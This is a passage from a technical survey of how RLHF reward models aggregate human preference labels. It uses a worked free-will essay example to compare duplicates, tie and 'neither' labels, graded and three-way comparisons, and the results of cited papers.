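Procaccia and colleagues also compared the standard and weighted methods on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies of descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the average rewards under the weighted method. They designed this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common duplicates are in real data.

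The proof doesn't cover the free-will example, because it assumes that annotators choose almost at random between two nearly identical responses. Here every annotator notices that L2 is weaker and votes for L. Suppose that C and N each have a weight of one third, and L and L2 have one sixth each. L's weighted win rate is then 60.0 percent and C's is 58.3 percent (counting a response as a tie with itself), so L still comes first. The weighting raises the number of annotators who must prefer L to L2 for L to come first from 80 to 90, but all 100 prefer L.

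A simpler fix is to treat L and L2 as one item and ignore the comparison between them. The libertarian position then loses to C 40 to 60 and beats N 65 to 35, as before. Procaccia and colleagues also suggest grouping responses this way, but because each response in a real dataset usually appears in only one comparison. Grouping requires the developer to record which position each response defends.

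### Scoring a response lower when everyone prefers it

In the duplicate example, everyone prefers L to L2, and L gets the higher reward. Borda's rule always scores one response above another if every annotator prefers it, because it must collect more wins. But a real reward model calculates rewards from features of the text instead of storing a separate reward for each response, and this restriction can make it reverse a preference that everyone shares.

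Ge and colleagues proved this in 2024 for linear reward models, which multiply each feature of a response by a weight and add up the results. In Micha (2025), *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a co-author of that work summarises it. A linear Bradley–Terry model can violate both unanimity and majority preferences, even when some other linear model would satisfy them. (A later paper, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof but says that it can be corrected.)

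*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with a small example. Its voters are principles rather than people, such as "be helpful" or "avoid toxic language", and each ranks responses by its own standard. Unanimity therefore matters more in practice, because three or four principles often all agree, while a hundred annotators rarely do.

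Their example needs only one voter. Suppose that each response has two features, detail and accuracy, and that the voter's score is half the detail plus the accuracy:

| Response | Detail | Accuracy | Voter's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voter ranks X first, then Z, then Y. The reward model also gives each feature a weight, but the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, so they can't both be large. The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.998 and accuracy a weight of 0.055. This puts Y above Z, although the only voter prefers Z.

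The model ranks Y above Z because X differs from both of them by far more than they differ from each other. Two of the three comparisons involve X, and the model predicts both more confidently when it puts nearly all its weight on detail. To rank Z above Y, it would have to give accuracy more weight than detail. Even moving to equal weights would add 0.20 to the loss on the comparisons with X and reduce the loss on the comparison between Y and Z by only 0.05.

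Real reward models don't have this explicit limit on their weights, but disagreement among voters has a similar effect. Very large score gaps fit the minority's labels badly, which keeps the weights from growing. With its weights limited in this way, the model mainly fits the comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with two more flexible kinds of reward model: polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width (at least two) and suitably bounded weights. The counterexamples get larger as the model does, because they must contain enough responses to use up its flexibility. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, but haven't proved it.

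Changing the data works better. If at least two voters disagree somewhere, a linear reward model provably respects unanimity, even for responses it has never seen, when the differences between compared responses meet two conditions: they point equally often in every direction, and they all have the same length. Both conditions matter, as unanimity can fail when the directions are even but the lengths are not. Majority preferences can be reversed even when both conditions hold. No real dataset is perfectly even, but a developer could rescale the differences to equal length, check which directions are rare, and give those comparisons more weight or collect more of them.

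Suppose a developer follows Coyne's advice on free will and collects separate judgments of accuracy, tone and even-handedness, then trains one reward model on all of them. A survey that beats an essay on all three could in principle receive the lower reward. The proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so it is much less clear how often this happens in practice. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear rewards with a method that penalizes the model for each unanimous or majority preference it reverses. On a dataset of real people's preferences, their method produced 16 percent fewer such reversals than linear Bradley–Terry. Reversals therefore also occur with real data, though most of them may involve majority rather than unanimous preferences. A developer can easily check for them by searching the labels for pairs on which every judgment agrees and comparing the rewards.

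### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why the standard method produces useful chatbots despite its many faults. Labels are expensive, so developers usually ask only one person about each pair of responses. Xiao and colleagues prove that if every pair has exactly one label, and one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model gives that response the highest reward. If the labels imply a complete and consistent ranking, the model recovers it.

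Borda scores make the proof easy to follow. With one label per pair, a response's score is the number of other responses it beats, so a response that beats all of them has the highest possible score. A case like the L2 example can't occur, because L can't gain 100 wins from one comparison while C gains 60.

But the theorem guarantees a winner only according to the collected labels, and most people may prefer a different response. In the free-will example, suppose the developer picks a random annotator for each of the three pairs. C, the Condorcet winner among the 100 annotators, wins both of its comparisons only 39 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.65). L wins both of its comparisons 26 percent of the time, and N does so 12 percent of the time. In the remaining 23 percent, the labels form a cycle and all three responses get the same reward.

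The result is worse if a single annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, as in Ouyang et al. The theorem still applies, but the winner is that annotator's favourite, which is L 40 percent of the time, N 35 percent and C 25 percent. The reward also doesn't reflect the 60 to 40 split, because a single label looks the same as unanimous agreement.

A large dataset may make up for some of this. If it contains many prompts about free will, each labelled by different annotators, a reward model that can't memorise every label will tend to average over the labels, which should bring its judgments closer to those of the whole population. This averaging should also bring back the Borda result and its sensitivity to duplicates, so the defence gets weaker as the reward model generalises better.

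Xiao and colleagues suggest a modification for developers who can afford several labels per pair. The developer replaces the labels on each pair with one label for the majority's choice, then fits the model as usual. Rewards then follow the number of rivals that each response beats, a voting method known as Copeland's rule. With L2 in the set, C beats three rivals, L beats two, L2 beats one and N beats none, so C is back in first place. Unanimous preferences are safe too, at least when every response can have its own reward. The price is that a 51 to 49 majority counts as much as a 100 to 0 one. (When majorities form a cycle, no rule can satisfy all of them.)

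### What real annotators disagree about

In theory, a standard reward model trained on every label should at least show how divided people are, because larger majorities produce larger gaps between rewards. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*.

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets for which they could obtain each annotator's judgments. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators who scored each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as divisive if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of the annotators had only slight preferences or none. By this definition, annotators were divided on 39 percent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

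The researchers then trained Bradley–Terry models and measured how strongly they favoured one response on new pairs. On MultiPref, a model trained on majority labels gave its preferred response an average 79 percent chance of winning when annotators agreed and 80 percent when they were divided. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67 and 66 percent, but they remained nearly equal. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on every label was slightly less confident when annotators were divided, as it should be, averaging 68 percent compared with 72 percent when they agreed.

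This is consistent with the mathematics, which describes a model that can fit every response freely. A neural network scoring new text has to rely on general patterns, and it may learn that most people like longer answers without learning when people disagree about that. The test sets were also small, with 127 agreed pairs and 178 divisive ones for MultiPref, and agreement among four annotators is weak evidence of wider agreement. If a population is split 80 to 20, four random members will all choose the same response about 41 percent of the time. Still, the finding gives reason not to read a large gap between C and L as a sign that few people prefer L. Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that output a range of scores.

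To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 divisive examples from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. One example could have several causes. These were the more common ones:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear prompt, open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
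| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects real differences between people, not careless labelling. But very little of it concerns values. Some people, for example, want a shorter answer about gold and silver necklaces. None of the ten categories is for moral, political or philosophical disagreement. The closest are those about refusals and safety, with examples such as whether a chatbot should explain how to discipline a pet physically.

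The findings are therefore weak evidence of how reward models treat disputes like the one over free will. But style could still decide a comparison in such a dispute. If 15 of the 60 annotators who chose C over L did so only because C's essay was shorter, and would otherwise have chosen L, L would win 55 to 45 when the essays were the same length.

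## Labels on two responses: forced choice, "neither", ties and repeats

Some of the standard model's problems start before training, with the question that annotators answer. Suppose the developer shows the 100 annotators only L, the libertarian essay, and N, the essay that denies free will, and makes them pick one. L wins 65 to 35, because the 25 compatibilists rank L above N. If the developer adds a "neither" button for people who reject both positions, and the compatibilists press it, the result is 40 for L, 35 for N and 25 for neither.

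So 25 of the 65 forced-choice votes for L came from people who think L is false. A 65 to 35 win puts L's reward 0.619 above N's, and with β at 0.1, a language model that starts out producing both equally often ends up producing L about 490 times as often as N. Without those 25 votes, L's reward is 0.134 above N's, and the model ends up producing L about four times as often.

The "neither" button can change which response is ahead. In the alternative group of annotators described earlier, 25 rank L first, 40 rank C first and 35 rank N first, and L again beats N 65 to 35 in a forced choice. If the 40 compatibilists in that group press "neither", N leads L 35 to 25. A developer who sees only the forced choices can't tell whether L or N has more supporters.

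### What "neither" does to the compromise

Suppose the original annotators compare all three pairs and press "neither" whenever the position they believe isn't on offer:

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| L against C | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| L against N | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| N against C | 35 | 25 | 40 |

If the developer drops the "neither" answers, the Bradley–Terry model fits the rest exactly. L's reward is 0.47 above C's, and N's is 0.34 above C's. C had the highest reward under forced choice and now has the lowest. As shown earlier, these rewards make a language model match the first-choice shares when β is 1.

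So the label format partly determines what the reward represents. A developer who wants the model to reflect the share of people who hold each position should offer "neither". A developer looking for a compromise needs to know how people rank the positions they reject, and a "neither" label doesn't record that ranking, including the compatibilists' preference for L over N. Asking annotators both which response is better and whether they accept the position it defends keeps both kinds of information. Answers to the first question would still split 65 to 35, and answers to the second would show that 25 of the 65 reject L.

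### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what each label format can reveal about a single pair of responses. They score a choice of the first response as +1, a choice of the second as −1, and anything else (a tie, a refusal, "cannot compare") as 0. Each annotator has a personal average, which is the mean score they would give if they answered the same question many times. Three quantities then describe the group:

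- The average preference, μ, is the mean of the personal averages.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of the personal averages, meaning the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean.
- The non-binary share, α, is the proportion of answers that score 0.

For L against N, suppose each annotator would give the same answer every time. Then μ is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 and α is 0.25. The personal averages are +1 or −1 for 75 annotators and 0 for the other 25, so the mean of their squares is 0.75, and τ is 0.75 − 0.05² = 0.7475.

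A forced choice hides most of this. Suppose that annotators who have no preference pick at random when they have to choose. A 50 to 50 result then fits three very different situations:

| Situation | Forced choice | Same annotator asked twice | "Neither" on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: everyone wavers between the two | 50 to 50 | Answers differ half the time | 50 to 50, nobody picks "neither" |
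| Two firm camps | 50 to 50 | Answers never differ | 50 to 50, nobody picks "neither" |
| Nobody can choose | 50 to 50 | Answers differ half the time | Everyone picks "neither" |

Repeats separate the firm camps from the other two situations, and the "neither" option separates the people who can't choose. A developer needs both to tell all three apart. The distinction matters because the situations call for different actions. If the split is noise, the developer can average it away. If there are two camps, it may be better to give users different answers, and if nobody can choose, the developer should ask a better question or let the chatbot hold back. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices, however many there are, can reliably decide between these actions. (Such labels also hide correlations between one person's choices, which is a reason to collect labels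 on three or more responses.)

Persistent disagreement is easy to calculate from repeats. Suppose that two different annotators disagree 50 percent of the time, and that one annotator who answers twice gives different answers 10 percent of the time. Persistent disagreement is twice the gap:

τ = 2 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.8

This follows from multiplying the two scores in each comparison. The product is +1 if the answers match and −1 if they differ, so its mean is 0 for different annotators and 0.8 for the same annotator. The mean for different annotators equals μ², and the mean for the same annotator equals the mean of the squared personal averages, so the difference between them, 0.8, is τ. Since τ can't exceed 1, most of the split comes from stable differences between people, and α is at most 0.2.

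The calculation assumes that people without a preference pick at random, and the free-will example violates this assumption. The 25 compatibilists reject both L and N, but they always choose L when they have to choose. If every annotator gives the same answer on every repeat, two different annotators disagree 45.5 percent of the time. The formula then gives a τ of 0.91, above the true value of 0.75, and implies that nobody wanted to answer "neither".

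Saravanan and colleagues also cover this case in an appendix. If people who would have answered "neither" lean towards one response, the forced-choice average is μ + cα, where c runs from −1 to 1 and measures the lean. Here it is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30, which corresponds to 65 percent for L. A developer who doesn't know c can't tell what produced the 65 to 35 result. It could come from 65 supporters of L and 35 people who reject both essays but always pick N. It could also come from no supporters of L, 35 supporters of N and 65 people who reject both but always pick L.

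They tested the theory only on synthetic data, simulating annotators in three situations like those in the table, with 512 forced choices per pair and up to 64 labels of each of the other kinds. Forced choices alone did little better than guessing, while all three formats together reliably identified the right action. The simulated annotators followed the assumptions of the proofs, so the test checks the formulas but not whether people behave that way. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a random choice look like a firm preference.

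If τ and α for a pair are both at least 0.2 away from the developer's cut-offs for action, about 240 labels with "neither" on offer, 3,800 repeated pairs of answers and 15,300 forced choices are enough to be 95 percent sure of choosing the right action. These figures are cautious upper limits, but a developer with a small budget should probably add the "neither" button first, because it needs the fewest labels.

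### Four reasons not to choose

People press "neither" for different reasons. Saravanan and colleagues show that one button reveals only the total number of people who don't choose, and that separate buttons for ties and incomparable responses are needed to split it. For contested questions, at least four reasons are worth separating:

| Reason | Example | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
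| Both are equally good | Two compatibilist essays of the same quality | Train the two rewards to be equal |
| Both are wrong | A compatibilist reads L and N | Ask for a separate rating of each, or a comparison with a third response |
| The two can't be compared | One essay is clearer, the other more thorough | Ask about each quality separately |
| No opinion | The annotator has never thought about free will | Leave the answer out |

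"Both are wrong" is the hardest answer to express in a reward model. Comparisons fix only the differences between rewards, so comparing the two essays can't record a low opinion of both. If the compatibilist also prefers the survey S to each of them, the developer learns that both belong below S. The answer is coherent when the positions are contraries, as L and N are, because contraries can both be false. If the responses defend a claim and its denial, someone who rejects both probably objects to the arguments or finds the question unclear.

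Philosophers have a test for telling a tie from a case where two things can't be compared. If two things are exactly equally good and one is made slightly worse, the other should now be better. An annotator who can't choose between C and L, but prefers L to the slightly weaker libertarian essay L2, should therefore prefer C to L2 if C and L are tied. If the annotator still can't choose between C and L2, they don't regard C and L as equal. Recording both comparisons as ties would require C's reward to equal both L's and L2's, which is impossible because L's reward is higher than L2's.

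Developers sometimes know why two outputs tied. *EditReward* (2025), a reward model for edited images, uses tied pairs in which one image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. Its developers turn each tie into two training examples with opposite labels, and report smoother training and more consistent gains. But if the reward is a single number, opposite labels on the same pair pull the two rewards together, as a tie would. The model keeps the information about which image was better at what only if it scores the two qualities separately.

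A tie may also reflect the prompt more than the responses. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets in which people compared answers from two chatbots, and 30 to 40 percent of the comparisons were draws. Draws were 1.37 times as common on very easy questions and 1.35 times as common on highly objective ones. Rating systems that ignored draws predicted results 1 to 3 percent more accurately than those that treated them as evidence of equal ability. The question of free will is neither easy nor objective, so a draw between L and N probably has a different cause from a draw on a simple factual question.

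### Training on ties

When two responses really are equally good, the developer can extend the Bradley–Terry model to allow for it. In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed that people notice a difference only if it is large enough. Their model subtracts a threshold θ from the lead:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − θ)

The chance of preferring B has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ is 0, there are no ties and the model is ordinary Bradley–Terry. When θ is 1.1, responses with equal rewards tie half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 wins 71 percent of the time, ties 25 percent and loses 4 percent. During training, a tie label pulls the two rewards together, whichever is higher.

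Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Unlike Rao and Kupper's, it keeps the Bradley–Terry rule that the odds between the two wins equal the ratio of the responses' strengths. (The constant in Davidson's formula is 2ν in Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, but ν in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), so anyone copying a value should check which version they have.)

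If the developer treats the 25 "neither" answers on L and N as ties, L's lead is 0.107 in Rao and Kupper's model and 0.134 in Davidson's, compared with 0.619 under forced choice. Davidson's model in effect counts a tie as half a win for each response. Across all three pairs, that gives L 110 points, N 102.5 and C 87.5, so C comes last here too. Treating "both are wrong" as a tie therefore has much the same effect as dropping the answer.

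Several teams have trained models on ties, though not on contested questions. Chen and colleagues built tie-aware versions of DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs, and tested them on translation and summarisation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence, scored them automatically, and treated the two with the closest scores as tied. Adding these pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO made the model's translations worse, because DPO had to treat one of two nearly equal translations as the winner. The tie-aware versions could use the same pairs without this decline in quality.

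*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used a version of Rao and Kupper's model on general chatbot data in which up to 30 percent of pairs were ties, meaning that GPT-4 had given both responses the same quality score. Its method predicted preferences better than DPO for both language models tested. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which presents a method for training video generators, reports that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gives the two items in a tied pair quite different rewards. The tie-aware model it uses keeps those rewards close together and still separates clear winners from losers.

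These results support using a tie-aware model when annotators find two responses equally good. They provide little evidence about people who reject both, since the ties in the two DPO experiments came from similar quality scores and not from such rejections.

### Degrees of preference

Annotators can also say how much better one response is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a scale from "negligibly better" through "slightly better" and "better" to "significantly better", in either direction, with a middle option for responses that are about equal. It proposes ordinal regression, in which the model divides the possible differences between two rewards into bands, one for each label, and learns the boundaries between them. Training moves the difference towards the band for the label given, which is near zero for "slightly better" and further out for "significantly better". Rao and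 Kupper's model is the simplest case, with one band for each winner and one for ties.

Graded labels would help with the duplicate essay L2. Under the standard model, L's reward was 1.08 above L2's, but the gap could stay small if annotators could call L "slightly better".

Grades also help with L and N. Suppose L is slightly better according to the 25 compatibilists and much better according to the 40 libertarians, while N is much better according to the 35 people who deny free will. A simple ordinal model with these two grades puts L about 0.21 above N, compared with 0.619 under forced choice, because the compatibilists' votes still count for L, but for less.

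Grades are also ambiguous. "Much better" may mean that the annotator is certain of a position, cares strongly about it, or thinks the other essay is badly written. People also use scales differently, so an annotator who calls everything "significantly better" has more influence than one who rarely uses that grade. The middle option in *Beyond Binary Preferences* combines two of the four reasons for not choosing, since it covers both people who find the responses equal and people who aren't sure.

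### Conflict within one annotator

An annotator may be unable to choose because they care about several things. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call this internal pluralism. Their main examples are decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers is conflicted because they have strong reasons on both sides, whereas someone who must choose between a plastic bag and an old sandwich is indifferent because they have hardly any reason to prefer either.

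Their model keeps the evidence for each side separate. For example, an annotator might want an account of free will to make sense of moral responsibility and to fit with science, and give the two aims equal weight. If L is better than N by 0.9 on responsibility and N is better than L by 0.8 on science, the weighted evidence is 0.45 for L and 0.40 for N, a total of 0.85 and a difference of 0.05. If L is instead compared with a light revision of itself that is 0.1 worse on responsibility and no different on science, there is 0.05 of evidence for L and none for the revision, so the difference is again 0.05.

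The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it predicts the same behaviour in both cases. In Flanigan and Si's model, people are indifferent when the total is below one threshold. They are in conflict when the total reaches that threshold but the difference, as a share of the total, is below a second threshold. With both thresholds at 0.25, this annotator is in conflict over L and N and indifferent between L and its revision.

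There is some evidence that people experience indecision when comparing two options. Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, in which each participant talked through three comparisons. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the interviews.

They then used simulations to find out whether reports of indecision help a learning algorithm. Each simulated person had five priorities with different weights, and the algorithm tried to work out the weights from 100 comparisons, picking the most informative comparison it could find each time. The error is the sum of the differences between the true and estimated weights, and can be at most 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the average errors were:

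| How the simulated person answers | Error after 100 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Reports indecision, and the algorithm uses it | 0.014 |
| Always chooses, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts | 0.16 |
| Reports indecision, and the algorithm drops those answers | 0.34 |

With indecision reports, the error fell below 0.05 after only about 25 comparisons. This makes sense because a choice shows only which side has more evidence, while a report of conflict shows that the two sides are nearly balanced, which rules out many more combinations of weights. One general "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for conflict and indifference. Dropping undecided answers did worst because they come from the comparisons where the person's priorities clash or hardly matter, so they aren't a random sample.

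In a separate simulation, undecided people who had to choose flipped a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves, rather than behaving as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The errors were then 14 to 24 percent of the maximum. The resulting decisions lost at most 2.6 percent of the available value on average, but 17 to 39 percent in the worst cases.

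Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated people report indecision accurately, whereas real people might press "undecided" to save effort. The advantage of allowing that answer may also be smaller when the algorithm can't choose the questions, as with most preference datasets. At the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about nearly everything, forced choices were more informative. The simulations also concern one person's priorities, so they don't show how much a reward model trained on many people would gain.

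Some preferences don't show up in pairwise labels even with an "undecided" option. In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, a person wants one of two recipients to get slightly more than half of the goods. When asked about each good separately, the person leans towards that recipient every time, so the algorithm learns to give that recipient everything. An annotator who wants a chatbot to defend L in 52 percent of conversations and N in 48 percent has the same problem. No single comparison lets them ask for a balance, so a developer who wants the chatbot to reflect a population should ask about the proportions directly.

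### Answers without opinions

An annotator with no opinion can still submit a label. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have the same problem, especially on questions about values, and should check whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them.

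In PRISM, one of their two datasets, some people scored the same chatbot reply more than once. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. In one of those 14, an annotator gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These classifications are matters of judgment, but a comparison of two essays on free will could easily produce the same kind of answer.

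They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This figure comes from the other dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100, so it doesn't show how many two-way choices would change. According to an appendix, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether the harm was above 50. They compared draws from all annotators with draws from only the more consistent half, so the filter removed far more than a few careless annotators. The verdict changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half.

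Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who carefully separates mild from serious prompts on the same theme could therefore count as inconsistent. The more consistent annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent annotators may reduce noise, but it also makes the standard stricter, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it leads to better reward models.

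Showing annotators the same pair twice is a better check for two-way labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this adds about $250 to a $5,000 project. In the free will example, a developer could show L and N again later in the session with their positions on the screen reversed, which would also catch annotators who always pick the response on the left.

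Annotators can be consistent in their answers and still interpret the question differently. Suppose half of them take "better" to mean "closer to the truth" and the other half take it to mean "better written". Both groups will pass every repeat test, and the developer may find that annotators disagree often and persistently even though they all hold the same view of free will. More repeats won't reveal the cause, but asking a few annotators to explain their choices probably will.

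## Labels on three or more responses

Two groups of people can give identical results on every pair of options and still disagree in very different ways. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three options, a, b and c. In a mixed population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In a split population, half the people rank the options a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a.

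| | Mixed population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Result for every pair | 50 to 50 | 50 to 50 |
| First choices for a | 33% | 50% |
| First choices for b | 33% | 0% |
| First choices for c | 33% | 50% |

If a, b and c are the free-will essays L, C and N, the split population has no compatibilists. Trained on pairs, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three essays the same reward in both populations, so the language model still produces C as often as before, even where nobody ranks it first. Repeating the pairwise questions doesn't help, since everyone in both populations may answer consistently. But asking people which of the three essays they like most distinguishes the two populations.

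### When pairs are enough

Ouaguenouni and colleagues sort preference data by the size of the set people choose from. For every set of options, their "plurality matrix" records the share of people who would rank each option first within that set. Pairwise results are the entries for sets of two, and first choices among L, C and N are the entries for a set of three.

They prove that larger sets can always add information. For any size k, there are two populations that match on every set of up to k options but differ on some set of k + 1. Three-way labels therefore also miss some differences between populations. In one of their examples with five options, one option comes first for 20 percent of people in one population and 15 percent in the other, yet the results for every pair and every set of three are the same.

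Still, sets of three are enough for several common measures of disagreement, such as rank variance, which is how much an option's rank varies from person to person. Among the original 100 annotators, 25 rank C first and 75 rank it second, so its rank variance is only 0.19. In the alternative group with the same pairwise totals, 40 rank C first, 45 second and 15 last, and the variance is 0.49. Pairs therefore can't show whether C is a safe compromise, as in the original group, or a divisive essay, as in the alternative one.

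Ouaguenouni and colleagues also describe two cases in which pairwise choices determine choices from larger sets. One is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to larger sets. It gives each option a single strength, and the option's share of first choices in any set equals its share of the set's total strength. The strengths can be calculated from pairwise choices and then used to predict choices from larger sets. The free-will example doesn't fit this model, and a developer could notice, because no set of rewards matches all three pairwise results. The misfit is harder to notice in the split population, because equal strengths match all the pairwise results perfectly but wrongly predict that a third of people will choose b from the full set, when nobody does.

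The other case is single-peaked preferences. Suppose the options lie along a line, as political parties may from left to right. Each person has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. With three options, this just means that nobody ranks the middle one last.

The original annotators are single-peaked on the line L, C, N, because none of them ranks C last. A developer who knows this can recover the first choices from the pairs:

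- L's first choices are the 40 annotators who prefer L to C. Anyone who prefers L to C must also prefer it to N, which is further away.
- N's first choices are the 35 who prefer N to C, for the same reason.
- C's first choices are the remaining 25.

The same method again gives 40, 35 and 25 for the alternative group, but this is wrong, because L has 25 first choices there and C has 40. The error comes from the 15 annotators who rank N first, L second and C last, since they prefer L to C but don't rank L first.

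Choosing the wrong line is just as bad. If the developer puts L in the middle, the pairs imply 60 first choices for C, 35 for N and 5 for L. The developer can't detect the error from the pairwise totals, which are consistent with any number of first choices for C from 25 to 60. The totals do rule out putting N in the middle, because that would give N a negative number of first choices.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues note that people who collect preferences rarely know the line in advance. For free will, the order L, C, N may not fit everyone's rankings. It looks natural because C combines the libertarian's belief in free will with accepting that determinism may be true. But libertarians and many people who deny free will agree that determinism would rule out free will, and some of them may regard compatibilism as a verbal trick and so rank C last.

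Ethical theories are harder to place on a line. Consequentialism judges acts by their outcomes, deontology by duties and rights, and virtue ethics by the character they express. A line based on the importance of outcomes would put consequentialism at one end, but it isn't clear which of the other two belongs in the middle. Someone who wants a theory to identify the right act may rank virtue ethics last, while someone who cares most about character may rank either of the others last. If each theory comes last for some people, the three can't be placed on a single line.

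Adding a response that surveys the positions can also make it impossible to place the responses on a line, even if it was possible before. When the developer adds such a survey, S, and every annotator ranks it second, C still has to lie between L and N, but S has to lie both between C and L and between C and N, which is impossible. Asking about three responses directly seems safer than relying on a line.

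### What a third response reveals

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* while studying a different problem, how to predict a person's choices from their earlier ones. Someone who likes one libertarian essay will probably like another, so people's rewards for the two essays are correlated. The standard model leaves out these correlations.

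An old puzzle about buses illustrates the problem. Half of a town's travellers prefer red buses and half prefer blue ones. A second company then starts running red buses, and travellers like the two red-bus companies equally. The standard model treats the new buses as a third independent option and predicts that two thirds of travellers will take a red bus, when in fact half still will. The model makes the same mistake when some of the essays being compared are near-duplicates.

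In their own model, every person has a personal reward for each response. Across the population, these rewards follow a joint normal distribution, with an average for each response and a correlation for each pair of responses. They prove that, with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise results. In the simplest case, all the averages are equal, and every pair splits 50 to 50 whatever the correlations are.

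With best-of-three labels, which record the response that each annotator likes most, the averages and correlations have only one solution (apart from the choice of scale). The proof combines these labels with pairwise results to recover how common each full ranking is. In the free-will example, everyone who prefers C to N either ranks C first or ranks L first, C second and N third. So:

share who rank L, C, N = share who prefer C to N − share who rank C first = 65 − 25 = 40

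The same subtraction also gives the correct result in the alternative group, 65 − 40 = 25. It works for all six rankings without any assumption about a line.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then tested how much this helps with prediction. They gave each model one person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two other items that person would prefer. In an artificial population where all items were equally popular on average but strongly correlated, the model trained on best-of-three labels was right 79 percent of the time, while the same model trained on pairs was right 50 percent, no better than guessing. This was the most favourable setting for three-way labels. When the items also differed in average popularity, both versions reached 95 percent.

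The real data came from ratings of films and jokes and rankings of sushi. Across 16 combinations of dataset and method, best-of-three labels improved the correlated model's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points over pairs. With these labels, it beat the standard model, which ignores correlations, by at most 2 points (from 66 to 68 percent on one of the sushi datasets), and usually not at all. The paper calls the improvement modest and explains that the average popularity of items dominates in these datasets. When the correlated model was trained on pairs, it did worse than the standard model in all 16 cases.

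Correlations may matter more when a developer has to choose several responses. For a sushi menu with two items, the standard model picks fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The model trained on best-of-three labels picks ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which many people dislike but tends to please those who care less for tuna. Similarly, in the free-will example, C and L have the highest Bradley–Terry rewards, but together they are the first choices of only 65 annotators, compared with 75 for L and N.

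### Two opposed types

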